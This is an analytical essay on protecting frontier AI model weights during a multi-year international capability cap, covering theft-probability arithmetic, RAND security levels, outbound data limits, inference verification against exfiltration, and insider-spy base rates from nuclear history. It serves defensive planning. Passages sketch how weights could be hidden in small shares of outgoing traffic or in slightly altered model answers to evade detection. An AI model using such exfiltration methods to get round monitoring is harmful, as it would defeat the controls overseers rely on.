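Defending 90% of the weights has no obvious meaning, because a thief who copies a model gets all of it. The 90% could be the probability that nobody steals the weights while the deal lasts. Over ten years, a 90% chance of no theft corresponds to a yearly theft rate of about 1.0%, a 99% chance to 0.1%, and a 99.9% chance to 0.01%. On this reading, total research transparency would allow a 10% cumulative theft probability, twice the 5% used as an example in the first section.

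It would also mean that the 38% leak is an average of two possible outcomes, not an outcome that could itself occur. There is a 90% chance that the weights stay safe and about 34% of progress leaks, and a 10% chance that someone steals them and about 84% leaks. A government deciding how much to spend on security needs to know about the 84% case.

Alternatively, thieves might get one model in ten. Plan A would produce a series of models as the ceiling rose, and losing one of the first would do much less harm than losing the one at which development pauses. Or outsiders might have a copy of the best model for a tenth of the time, such as the last year of ten. The probability of theft is the most useful of these measures for setting a security standard, because it converts directly into a yearly rate.

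Relying on compute widens the gap between the average and worst-case leak. If 80% of progress came from compute instead of 50%, the average leak under total research transparency would fall from 38% to 21%. But a theft of the weights would then leak 93%, since the weights would contain most of what the public research did not.

The design also creates unusual opportunities for theft. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, which would put strangers' code on the machines that hold the weights. Companies would also have to send finished weights to other data centres that serve customers.

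To prevent theft over the network, Plan A would limit outgoing data from a research site to about one megabyte per second. Researchers would bid for that capacity, and everything sent would go into a public archive. At the full rate, sending a 1,000-gigabyte file would take less than 12 days. Alexander writes that stealing weights over such a connection would take decades, but that is true only if the model is enormous or the thief has a tiny share of the connection.

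Somebody would probably notice a thief using the whole connection. A more careful thief might hide pieces of the file in 1% of the outgoing traffic, and an accomplice could collect them from the public archive without contacting the site. This would take about 3.2 years, by which time the model would be obsolete in a race, but perhaps not under a long pause.

### A deal with even odds of lasting ten years

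Another of the authors estimates a 50% chance that the deal will break down or degrade significantly within its first ten years. If the yearly chance h is constant, then (1 - h)^10 = 0.5, so

h = 1 - 0.5^(1/10)

or about 6.7% a year. At that rate, the deal has a 71% chance of lasting five years and a 25% chance of lasting twenty. The true rate probably varies. Alexander contrasts the START nuclear treaties, which held for decades, with the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A new AI deal could be most fragile early on, before either side had much experience of the other's inspectors.

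An early collapse of the deal would make the security problem only slightly easier by shortening the time the weights need protection. With a yearly theft rate of 0.5%, including the risk of collapse lowers the chance of a theft while a ten-year deal is still in force from 4.9% to about 3.5%. A company aiming for a total chance of 5% could accept a yearly rate of about 0.7% instead of 0.5%.

Even that allowance is risky, because weights might stay valuable after the deal ended. The 50% estimate includes deals that weaken without ending. For example, inspectors might lose access to some sites while the ceiling formally stayed in force. Covert projects would then be easier to run, and stolen weights would be more useful to them.

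A complete breakdown of the deal could also prolong the weights' value. Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips there against the other, but each could destroy its own before they were captured. Both would then fall back on smaller, agreed reserves of chips. With so much of the world's compute gone, nobody could quickly train a better model, and those from the last years of the deal might remain the best for some time. Each country would also have to destroy every copy of the weights on its site, since a captured disk could be as useful to a rival as the data centre itself.

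### A ceiling that rises in steps

If the ceiling rises, a stolen model falls behind at the next step instead of keeping its value until the cap ends. For a fixed cap of T years and a yearly theft rate p, the first section put the expected loss at about pT²/2 years of protection. If the cap rises in n equal steps, and each step makes older models worthless to a thief, the expected loss becomes

pT² / (2n)

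At a yearly theft rate of 0.5%, a fixed ten-year cap has an expected loss of 13 weeks. Dividing the ten years into five two-year steps reduces the expected loss to less than three weeks. The chance of at least one theft is still about 5%, because there is always a current model to steal.

This protects against a thief who wants to keep up with the leaders, such as a rival company or a government outside the deal. It gives much less protection against a covert project with 0.5% of the world's compute, which might be unable to build even the previous model and would benefit from stealing it. It also does little to protect against terrorists. A model that can help someone design a dangerous virus can still do so after a better one appears, though the better one may have helped others prepare defences.

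Plan A also stops raising the capability cap in the mid-2030s. The pause lasts until about 2040 in the scenario, while Alexander describes about ten years of work on alignment. A company would therefore have to protect a model at the level of the best human experts for five to ten years. Keeping the total probability of theft to 5% over that period would require a yearly probability of 0.5% to 1.0%. Plan A says secure weights will probably be necessary once AI reaches that level. The model that needs protection the longest would also be the most dangerous one made before the handover.

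The length of each step is also uncertain because the plan has no formal way to decide when to raise the ceiling. A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan details how each country could destroy the other's compute but offers no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that learn while they work. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree on a ban.

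One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. Even if it would, a loose arrangement leaves a company unable to tell whether its best model will be at the ceiling for one year or six. The critic also thinks governments will hesitate to sign a deal that gives a rival so much power over their economies unless it includes rules for resolving disagreements.

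On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

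A requirement to prove safety could hold companies back for years if they took it seriously, but it also means nobody can know in advance how long the weights must be protected. If research on monitoring AI went well, companies might move past a limit within months, and the old models would soon lose their value. If the research stalled, the same models could stay at the limit for a decade.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure the week before and published the company's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,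 quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than counting compute alone, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks such as writing code. He added that companies could manipulate loss, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

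Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

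It would also make some stolen weights more valuable over time. A model that had completed only pretraining could be exactly at the limit and remain the best permitted starting point until the limit rose. A thief could keep improving a stolen copy as post-training methods got better, and those methods would be public under total research transparency. At Ivanov's rate, two years of such improvements would add about 14 points, roughly a year's progress at the open-weight frontier. Companies would have to guard these unfinished models as carefully as the products they sell.

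### Whether monitored chips make theft harmless

Plan A calls for strong protection of weights but says that a leak would not necessarily be fatal. A thief needs chips to use a model, and under the deal auditors would monitor nearly all chips. If this monitoring makes a stolen model useless, the weights need much less protection.

Monitoring would limit how widely a thief could use the model. In the scenario, the signatories run millions or even billions of expert-level AIs, far more than a covert project with a million H100s could run. But sixteen H100s can hold a model with a trillion parameters, as the previous section noted, so a million could run about 62,500 copies, or about 6,250 copies of a model ten times larger. If each copy worked as well as a leading scientist, the project would have the equivalent of thousands of researchers working around the clock.

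A theft would also save a covert project years of training. The authors calculate that a covert project would need more than a decade to build AI that could rapidly improve itself. One of them estimates a chance of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the parties to the deal or comes close enough to force them to respond. That figure presumably averages over cases with and without a theft. The chance would be higher after a theft, because the project would start from a model it could not have trained.

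Small groups need even fewer chips. One hidden cluster of sixteen could be enough for terrorists who wanted help with a weapon. That number will probably fall. Alexander expects improvements in chips and algorithms to make dangerous training possible on university equipment within a few decades, and running a finished model takes less computing power than training one. The longer the cap lasts, therefore, the less monitoring protects against stolen weights.

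It also ends if the deal collapses. Suppose a government steals a model two years into the deal and leaves it unused on a disk. At a breakdown rate of 6.7% a year, the deal has a 43% chance of failing or seriously degrading within the next eight years. The government might then be able to run the model on whatever chips it still had, with no auditors watching. A government that expected to leave the deal would have good reason to steal the weights first, so a breakdown would be more likely after a theft than this calculation assumes.

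## RAND's security levels and the time they cover

To keep the chance of theft over a ten-year cap at 5%, a company would need a yearly theft rate of about 0.5%. Security teams don't usually express their work in such rates, and people discussing how well AI companies protect their weights mostly use the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defines each level by the attackers a company should be able to stop, and doesn't specify a period for any level. Converting a level into a yearly rate therefore requires assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

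### How RAND built the scale

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. From the interviews and published cases, it listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. It sorted these "attack vectors" into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found
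- using someone else's credentials, such as a stolen password
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacking the AI software, or copying the model through its answers
- reaching isolated data, for example by picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- getting physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover
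- tampering with suppliers' products or services
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

Attackers have used the vast majority of these in the real world. RAND included the others because experts thought they were likely to come into use or said that secret examples existed.

The team also divided attackers into five classes by their people, money and time. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, summarises them roughly as follows.

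| Class | Typical operation | Budget | Time | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | $1,000 | Days | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or low-priority attempts | $10,000 | Weeks | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, with about 10 professionals | $1 million | Months | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by intelligence agencies, with about 100 people | $10 million | A year | SL4 |
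| OC5 | The top priorities of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people | $1 billion | Years | SL5 |

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion and do not directly give the probability of theft.

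If a vector scored above 1 for a class of attacker, RAND required the matching security level to include a defence against it. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can reach SL3 without defending against them.

### What SL5 means

RAND compares an OC5 operation to one in which 1,000 people spend years and up to $1 billion. Their expertise in fields such as hacking, spying and physical break-ins is years ahead of anything publicly known. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades, along with legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC5 includes only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most.

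These figures are an upper limit, so RAND's levels do not cover a larger operation. A state might well spend more than $1 billion to obtain a model that nobody could lawfully surpass for ten years.

RAND describes SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the leading cyber powers. For the other four levels, it writes that the system "can likely thwart" the attackers in question. The SL5 wording is weaker and, taken literally, would include a system that stopped six in ten of these operations.

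Under SL5, a model's weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Everyone who enters the facility is supervised, and only extremely reliable suppliers may provide hardware or software. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each of the eight, only one operation in 256 would succeed. Real layers are rarely so independent, since they may share an administrator, a supplier or a design error, and an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights elsewhere avoids all of them.

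### From one operation to ten years

RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation. RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if attackers are likely to make many attempts. This matters even at SL4, because RAND says the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If five a year targeted the same AI company and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success over ten years would be about 40%.

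For SL5, one commenter in an online debate about AI companies' safety plans suggested a rough conversion. On this reading, a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. A ten-year cap contains five such periods, so the cumulative theft probability is

1 - 0.9^5 = 41%, or 1 - 0.8^5 = 67%

Dean defines his version of each level, for weights, as a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months. That standard suits a scenario as short as *AI 2027*, but if the 5% risk recurred every two months for ten years, a theft would be almost certain.

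| Protection | Yearly theft rate | Theft within 7 months | Theft within 2 years | Theft within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of holding for two months | 26.5% | 16% | 46% | 95% |
| 80% chance of holding for two years | 10.6% | 6% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% chance of holding for two years | 5.1% | 3% | 10% | 41% |
| Needed for a 5% total over ten years | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

If SL5 is read as covering two years, it provides about the right level of security for a race, in which a stolen model keeps its value for about seven months. For a ten-year cap, the yearly theft rate would have to be 10 to 20 times lower. A company would need 99% confidence that it could keep its weights secure for two years.

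The ten-year figures assume that the chance of theft in each two-year period is independent of the others. If the main doubt is whether the design has a hidden flaw that attackers would exploit early, the ten-year chance of theft could stay near 10 to 20%. It would also be 10 to 20% if only one top-priority effort took place in the decade. If two states each kept up an independent effort throughout, it would be 65 to 89%. Even the lowest of these figures, 10%, is double the 5% budget.

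### Whether anyone can protect a file in use

In the same debate, a critic with experience of formal security work objected to the two-year reading. The critic said that state-proof security does not exist, and that RAND's measures would not give 80% protection for two years against one of the Chinese state's top three priorities. The reply was that "top priority" meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, not a national goal on a level with the survival of the state. The critic accepted that this was a smaller threat, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use against it for two years.

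A company can keep idle weights encrypted on a disk in a safe, but weights in use have to be unencrypted for the chips to compute with them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements, that this makes the chips' computing cores attractive targets for physical attack. They add that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features are meant to stop.

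RAND's own experts were just as divided. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the critic is right and a top-priority effort has a 50% chance of success in each two-year period, the chance of theft over ten years is 97%.

The critic also expected companies to reject the rules on isolation and suppliers. In the critic's experience, organisations told that only a strict measure will work tend to adopt a weaker one and call it equivalent. The critic thought it more useful to plan for what happens after a theft, though companies would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail. A model kept offline under a cap would avoid part of the problem because it would not be in use.

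### Limits on outgoing data

A slow outgoing connection protects weights because the file is so large. The highest safe rate is roughly

file size / protection period

In Dean's forecast, the leading model takes up 10 terabytes in April 2027. Stealing it in two months would require transferring about 1.9 megabytes a second. A limit of about 32 kilobytes a second, one-sixtieth of that rate, would make the theft take ten years. Under Plan A's limit of one megabyte a second, it would take less than four months.

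The limit must be stricter still, because a thief may be able to compress the weights or take only some of them. RAND notes that a model stored at lower numerical precision still performs well. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any one piece of text, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises security teams to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. That lowers the ten-year limit for the 10-terabyte model to about 3.2 kilobytes a second.

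RAND suggests, as an example, limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. That leaves a large margin in a race, but over ten years, output at that limit would add up to 10% of the file, which on RAND's assumption may be all a thief needs. To keep leaks during a ten-year cap to no more than a tenth of that amount, a company would have to set the limit at 0.1% a year.

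The same problem affects allowances for individual researchers. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. For a one-terabyte model with an effective size of 100 gigabytes, one researcher would need a little over eight years to extract all the weights. That is too slow to be useful in a race, but it fits within a ten-year cap. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months.

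Such low limits would also restrict customers. At 3.2 kilobytes a second, a model can output about 500 words a second, enough for perhaps a hundred people reading at normal speed. A research site or a government office could work within that limit, but a public chatbot could not. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some called an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

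A service with many users needs a way to detect weights hidden in its ordinary traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that a separate, trusted machine check whether the model would have produced the answers the service sends out. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can then change each answer only slightly, so each one carries very little stolen data. The researchers estimate that this check would lengthen the covert theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

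Rinberg and colleagues reason that when a leak takes months or years, the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. Two hundred days is close to the seven months for which a stolen model keeps its value today. Under a ten-year cap, the same protection would have to be about 18 times stronger, before allowing for compression. The thief's job would also be easier under a cap, because the file may never change and a piece copied in the first year would then still fit one copied in the ninth. In a race, the thief has to start again whenever a new model replaces the old one.

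A speed limit gives the owner time, which helps only if someone is looking for a leak. Over ten years, even modest detection helps a great deal. If the owner has a 5% chance of noticing the leak in any given month, a thief who needs two months has a 90% chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who needs ten years has only a 0.2% chance. If the monthly chance of detection is 0.5%, the ten-year thief still succeeds more than half the time.

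### Where security stands in 2026

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* described an SL5 facility that organisations could build now with proven technology. It would run finished models but not train new ones. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for passing data between the parts work as specified.

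The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They might be more practical under a cap, because a company whose best model will stay the same for years could perhaps work with fixed software, while one that has to release a better model every few months can't. RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so the facility's security has yet to be tested.

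Thiergart and colleagues cover training and research as well. They published their draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier companies. They call for a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" for the machines that directly handle the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware must limit how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make training one model across several sites impractical.

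The draft does not yet give a figure for the speed limit, but says that companies should make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. A cap would set that time scale, and a company that had chosen its speed limit with a race in mind would have to lower it. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though it raises the question of whether this gives enough assurance. Rival governments that had signed a cap would probably want to inspect the buildings themselves.

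The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A cap could easily begin before they were ready. At a yearly theft rate of 13%, the chance of theft during a six-month wait would be 7%, more than the 5% allowed for the whole ten years. Some security specialists seem to think the present rate is at least that high. At a workshop in November 2024, according to Dean, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. If "most likely" means better than even odds over those five years, their view implies a yearly rate of at least 13%.

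NIST, the American standards agency, has drafted a guideline on threats to AI data centres and possible solutions. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, has published a paper with Anthropic on protecting models while they serve users. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States could reach SL5 if it needed to. Fifteen of the workshop's 27 participants disagreed that reaching SL5 would take less than six months, even if AI security became the government's top defence priority, with a budget of over $100 billion.

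Companies are well short of SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice at frontier companies does not reach it, and that on the present path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection, including limits on outgoing traffic. It said it was aiming to stop non-state attackers such as criminal groups and did not claim to be able to stop a state that specifically targeted it, so the protection it described is closest to SL3.

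Dean's estimate for December 2024 was lower. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and Google possibly at level 3, partly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could work with the weights. He expected a leading American company to reach level 3 by December 2026. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this will probably become rarer. RAND's benchmark for level 2 forbids storing weights on laptops, so a company that allowed it would not meet that level.

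### What lasts and what needs renewing

Some of these defences should work almost as well in the tenth year of a cap as in the first. A windowless room with shielded walls does not become outdated, and a data diode keeps working until it breaks or someone bypasses it with another cable. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures like these because companies must plan them years ahead. The hardware that limits outgoing data also lasts, but the limit may need to change. If a new compression method halves the effective size of the weights, the same limit protects them for half as long.

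If chips last about five years, a ten-year cap would involve replacing every chip at least once. Each delivery gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the hardware, and each discarded drive could still hold a copy of the weights. Makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, and the SL5 draft calls for buyers to test a sample of each purchase.

Software ages fastest. At SL3, RAND wants companies to install critical security updates within two days on staff devices and within seven on the systems that run their services. A facility that never updates its software avoids malicious updates, but it keeps any flaws it started with. Mathematical proofs reduce flaws in the parts they cover, but they can't rule out a kind of attack that nobody had thought of when the engineers wrote the specification.

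People also change, which is why the SL5 draft would have staff with the most sensitive access rescreened every 13 months. RAND's stricter 2024 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months from SL3 upwards. Over ten years, staff would go through about nine rounds of screening under the draft, or twenty under RAND's benchmark. If a team of 50 replaces a fifth of its members each year, about 150 people will have learned how the site works after ten years. A company that can't release better models may also earn less and be tempted to save money on guards and testing.

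Attackers will also become more capable. RAND's scores reflect what was feasible in 2024, and its classes depend on how many skilled people an attacker can afford. AI could provide much of that skill cheaply. In Dean's scenario, a leading company's AI matches a team of 250 top hackers on one-day tasks by August 2027. A criminal group with that kind of help might do what only an intelligence agency could do before. A site that met SL5 when the cap began could therefore drop to SL4 even if nothing at the site changed, so inspectors would have to keep testing it against current attackers.

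## Insider theft, from Los Alamos to AI companies

Shielded walls and slow network links do little to stop theft by a person whose job is to work with the weights. Frontier AI companies haven't existed long enough to show how often such people steal, but the long record of nuclear and intelligence work yields two very different yearly rates of theft per person. Depending on which rate is used, a company could trust either thousands of people or about five with its weights through a ten-year cap.

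### The spies at Los Alamos

America's Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Security there was stricter than at any AI company. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, armed guards watched a barbed-wire fence, censors read outgoing mail, and staff could not travel more than 100 miles or see relatives. Anyone who met a friend by chance had to report it in detail. Staff vetting was looser. Formal clearance was slow and the laboratory was doubling in size about every nine months, so from September 1943 members could vouch for one another's loyalty.

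At least four people at the laboratory passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

| Spy | Work at Los Alamos | Years there | Investigators identified him | Public learned of him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist | 1944–46 | 1949 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist on the plutonium bomb | 1944–46 | 1950 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | 1944–46 | 1950 | 1950 |
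| Oscar Seborer | Army technician on detonator circuits | 1944–46 | 1955 | 2019 |

Fuchs was already a Soviet source when he arrived with the British team, which Britain had vetted. Hall, then 19, offered to help the Soviets while on leave in New York in October 1944. He later said he wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb. Greenglass worked for a spy ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

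Decoded Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall, whom the fence and the censors had failed to catch. OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that American codebreakers began to read the wartime cables in 1946 because the Soviets had misused a cipher that should have been unbreakable. The government never prosecuted Hall, because the cables were its only real evidence and it did not want to reveal in court that it could read them.

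Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found Seborer's story in a few dozen of the tens of thousands of pages that the FBI had released. Earlier loyalty checks had turned up his communist connections, but the bureau had no sign that he was a spy until late 1954, more than three years after he sailed for Europe in July 1951, never to return. The first sign came when an informant inside the American Communist Party noticed a lawyer asking after some friends in Moscow. A year later the lawyer wrote on a slip of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the slip.

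The theft had already helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb before any of the four was arrested. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a device that *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) describes as similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The four did unequal damage. Los Alamos National Laboratory checked Seborer's career against its classified records and concludes that he probably knew a good deal about the bomb's firing circuit but had a limited view of the rest. It judges Fuchs to have been by far the most harmful. A bomb design is spread across many people's work, so spies can take only the parts they have access to. But model weights are a single file, so a junior technician who can copy it is as dangerous as the chief scientist.

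### A yearly rate for a top-priority target

Atomic Archive puts the laboratory's staff at 3,000 at the wartime peak and about 1,000 by October 1945. If the staff had doubled every nine months until August 1945, they would have worked about 2,900 person-years by then and roughly 1,000 more by mid-1946. Four spies in about 4,000 person-years is a rate of about 1 in 1,000 staff per year. With only four cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 390.

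The result also depends on who is counted. The whole Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak (Wellerstein 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). If it averaged 75,000 people over three years, the same four spies would give a rate of only 1 in 56,000. But most of those people poured concrete or watched dials and could not have stolen a bomb design. Even at Los Alamos, only some army technicians had the white badges that let them into the most restricted areas. Counting only people with real access would push the rate above 1 in 1,000.

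The number of known spies has also grown over time. Until 1995 the public knew of only two at Los Alamos, and the same calculation would have given 1 in 2,000. OSTI notes that some sources mentioned in the cables remain unidentified, though it doesn't say how many of them worked on the bomb.

### One theft that lasted thirty years

The Los Alamos spies helped one country build a bomb a few years sooner than it would have without them. The effects of a theft can last much longer when outsiders have no quick way to catch up, as happened after a theft in the Netherlands in the 1970s.

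Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In late 1974, Khan spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo helping translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. Dutch officials grew suspicious in 1975, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December with copies of designs and lists of suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

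Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya gave up its equipment after 2003, almost thirty years after the theft, but Iran went on to install thousands of machines based on the stolen design.

Urenco had moved on to better centrifuges long before then. The old designs kept their value because export controls and secrecy stopped most countries from developing their own, much as a capability cap would stop outsiders from training their own models. Khan's buyers still needed years to learn to make rotors that spin at very high speeds without breaking, whereas a buyer of stolen weights would need only chips and a few competent engineers. Khan could also sell the same designs three times and still keep them, as a thief could with weights.

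### How rare espionage is among people with clearances

Los Alamos was an extreme case, and the longer record of American espionage suggests a much lower rate. A 2017 study by Katherine Herbig for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's centre for research on personnel security, covered 209 Americans involved in espionage from 1947 to 2015. The number of Americans with security clearances has varied between roughly two and a half and five million. Assuming an average of three million, 209 cases in 69 years is about one per million cleared people per year.

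That is a thousandth of the Los Alamos rate. Part of the difference is that most cleared people, such as a clerk who handles shipping schedules, know nothing that a foreign service would work hard to obtain, so they may never receive an offer. The PERSEREC count is also imperfect, since it includes people without clearances and people the FBI caught before they passed anything on.

Both rates count only known spies. Nobody knows what share of spies investigators eventually catch, but if it is half, the true rates are twice as high. Catching them can take decades. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets in about 1967 and continued until 1985. Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001. If spying careers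 of 16 to 22 years are at all common, a count that stopped in 2015 missed many people who began spying after 2000.

A long career matters less for stealing weights, because a thief needs to copy the file only once. But a thief who avoids detection can leave the owner unaware of the theft for years. Someone as careful as Montes could copy a model in the first year of a ten-year cap, and the cap could expire before anyone found out. Meanwhile, inspectors would calculate breakout times without accounting for the stolen copy.

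### From one person to a whole staff

Let r be the chance that one person with access steals the weights in a given year. The chance that this person does not is 1 - r. If N people have access and act independently, the chance that none of them steals that year is (1 - r)^N. Over T years, the chance that nobody steals is

(1 - r)^(N × T)

and the cumulative theft probability is one minus that. The table applies the two rates to a ten-year cap.

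| People with access | At 1 in a million a year | At 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | More than 99.9% |

To keep the total risk of theft at 5%, a company could give access to about 5,100 people at the lower rate but only five at the higher one. Neither limit leaves any allowance for theft by hackers.

The higher rate seems the better guide to how hard a state would try to steal the weights. Weights that nobody may lawfully surpass would be among the world's most valuable secrets, and foreign intelligence services would try to recruit people with access to them. But a modern company could do better than Los Alamos, which hurried its clearances and had an unusual number of young people with communist sympathies at a time when the Soviet Union was an American ally.

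Some staff might still share Hall's motive, though. Under a cap, one or two countries could hold the strongest models for a decade, and some of the people working there might come to think that others should have them too. They wouldn't need to be bribed or blackmailed into stealing the weights.

A rate of 1 in 30,000 is about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If we use it as our guess, the chance of theft over ten years is 1.7% for a list of 50 people, which fits within a 5% budget, and 28% for a list of 1,000, which far exceeds it.

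The formula treats people as independent, but Walker brought in his brother, his son and a friend, and at least two of Seborer's brothers belonged to the same Soviet group. Such recruitment makes thefts cluster. For a given average number of thieves, clustering lowers the chance of having any, but it makes a theft more likely to succeed if there is one. The formula also treats r as constant, but a person's circumstances change. Walker had been in the Navy for about twelve years and was short of money when he walked into the Soviet embassy.

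### What turnover adds

Most of a team can leave within ten years, so a headcount can greatly understate the number of people involved. Wellerstein estimates from a once-secret personnel report that the Manhattan Project hired about 610,000 people in total, almost five times its peak workforce. In an average month, 20% of workers left during construction at the Hanford plutonium site, and 6.6% of those who ran the plants left at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium.

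In the formula above, replacing one employee with another changes nothing, because N × T counts years of access and not people. Turnover adds risk when some recruits arrive already intending to steal. Fuchs did, and so did Montes, whom Cuban intelligence had recruited before she joined the agency. Let e be the chance that a new recruit is such a person, and a the fraction of staff who are replaced each year. The number of people who ever have access is then N × (1 + a × T), and the chance that nobody steals becomes

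(1 - r)^(N × T) × (1 - e)^(N × (1 + a × T))

At the turnover assumed in the previous section, a fifth of the staff each year, the team of 50 would employ a total of 150 people over ten years, and a staff of 1,000 would employ 3,000. If one recruit in 10,000 is a plant, hiring adds a risk of about 1.5% that the small team takes on at least one, and about 26% for the large staff. These figures don't count employees who turn after joining.

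Los Alamos administrators tried to minimize technical turnover, partly for security. When the draft took young scientists anyway, the army sent them back to the laboratory as soldiers. By the end of the war, three of the four spies, all but Fuchs, were soldiers in the army's technical detachment there.

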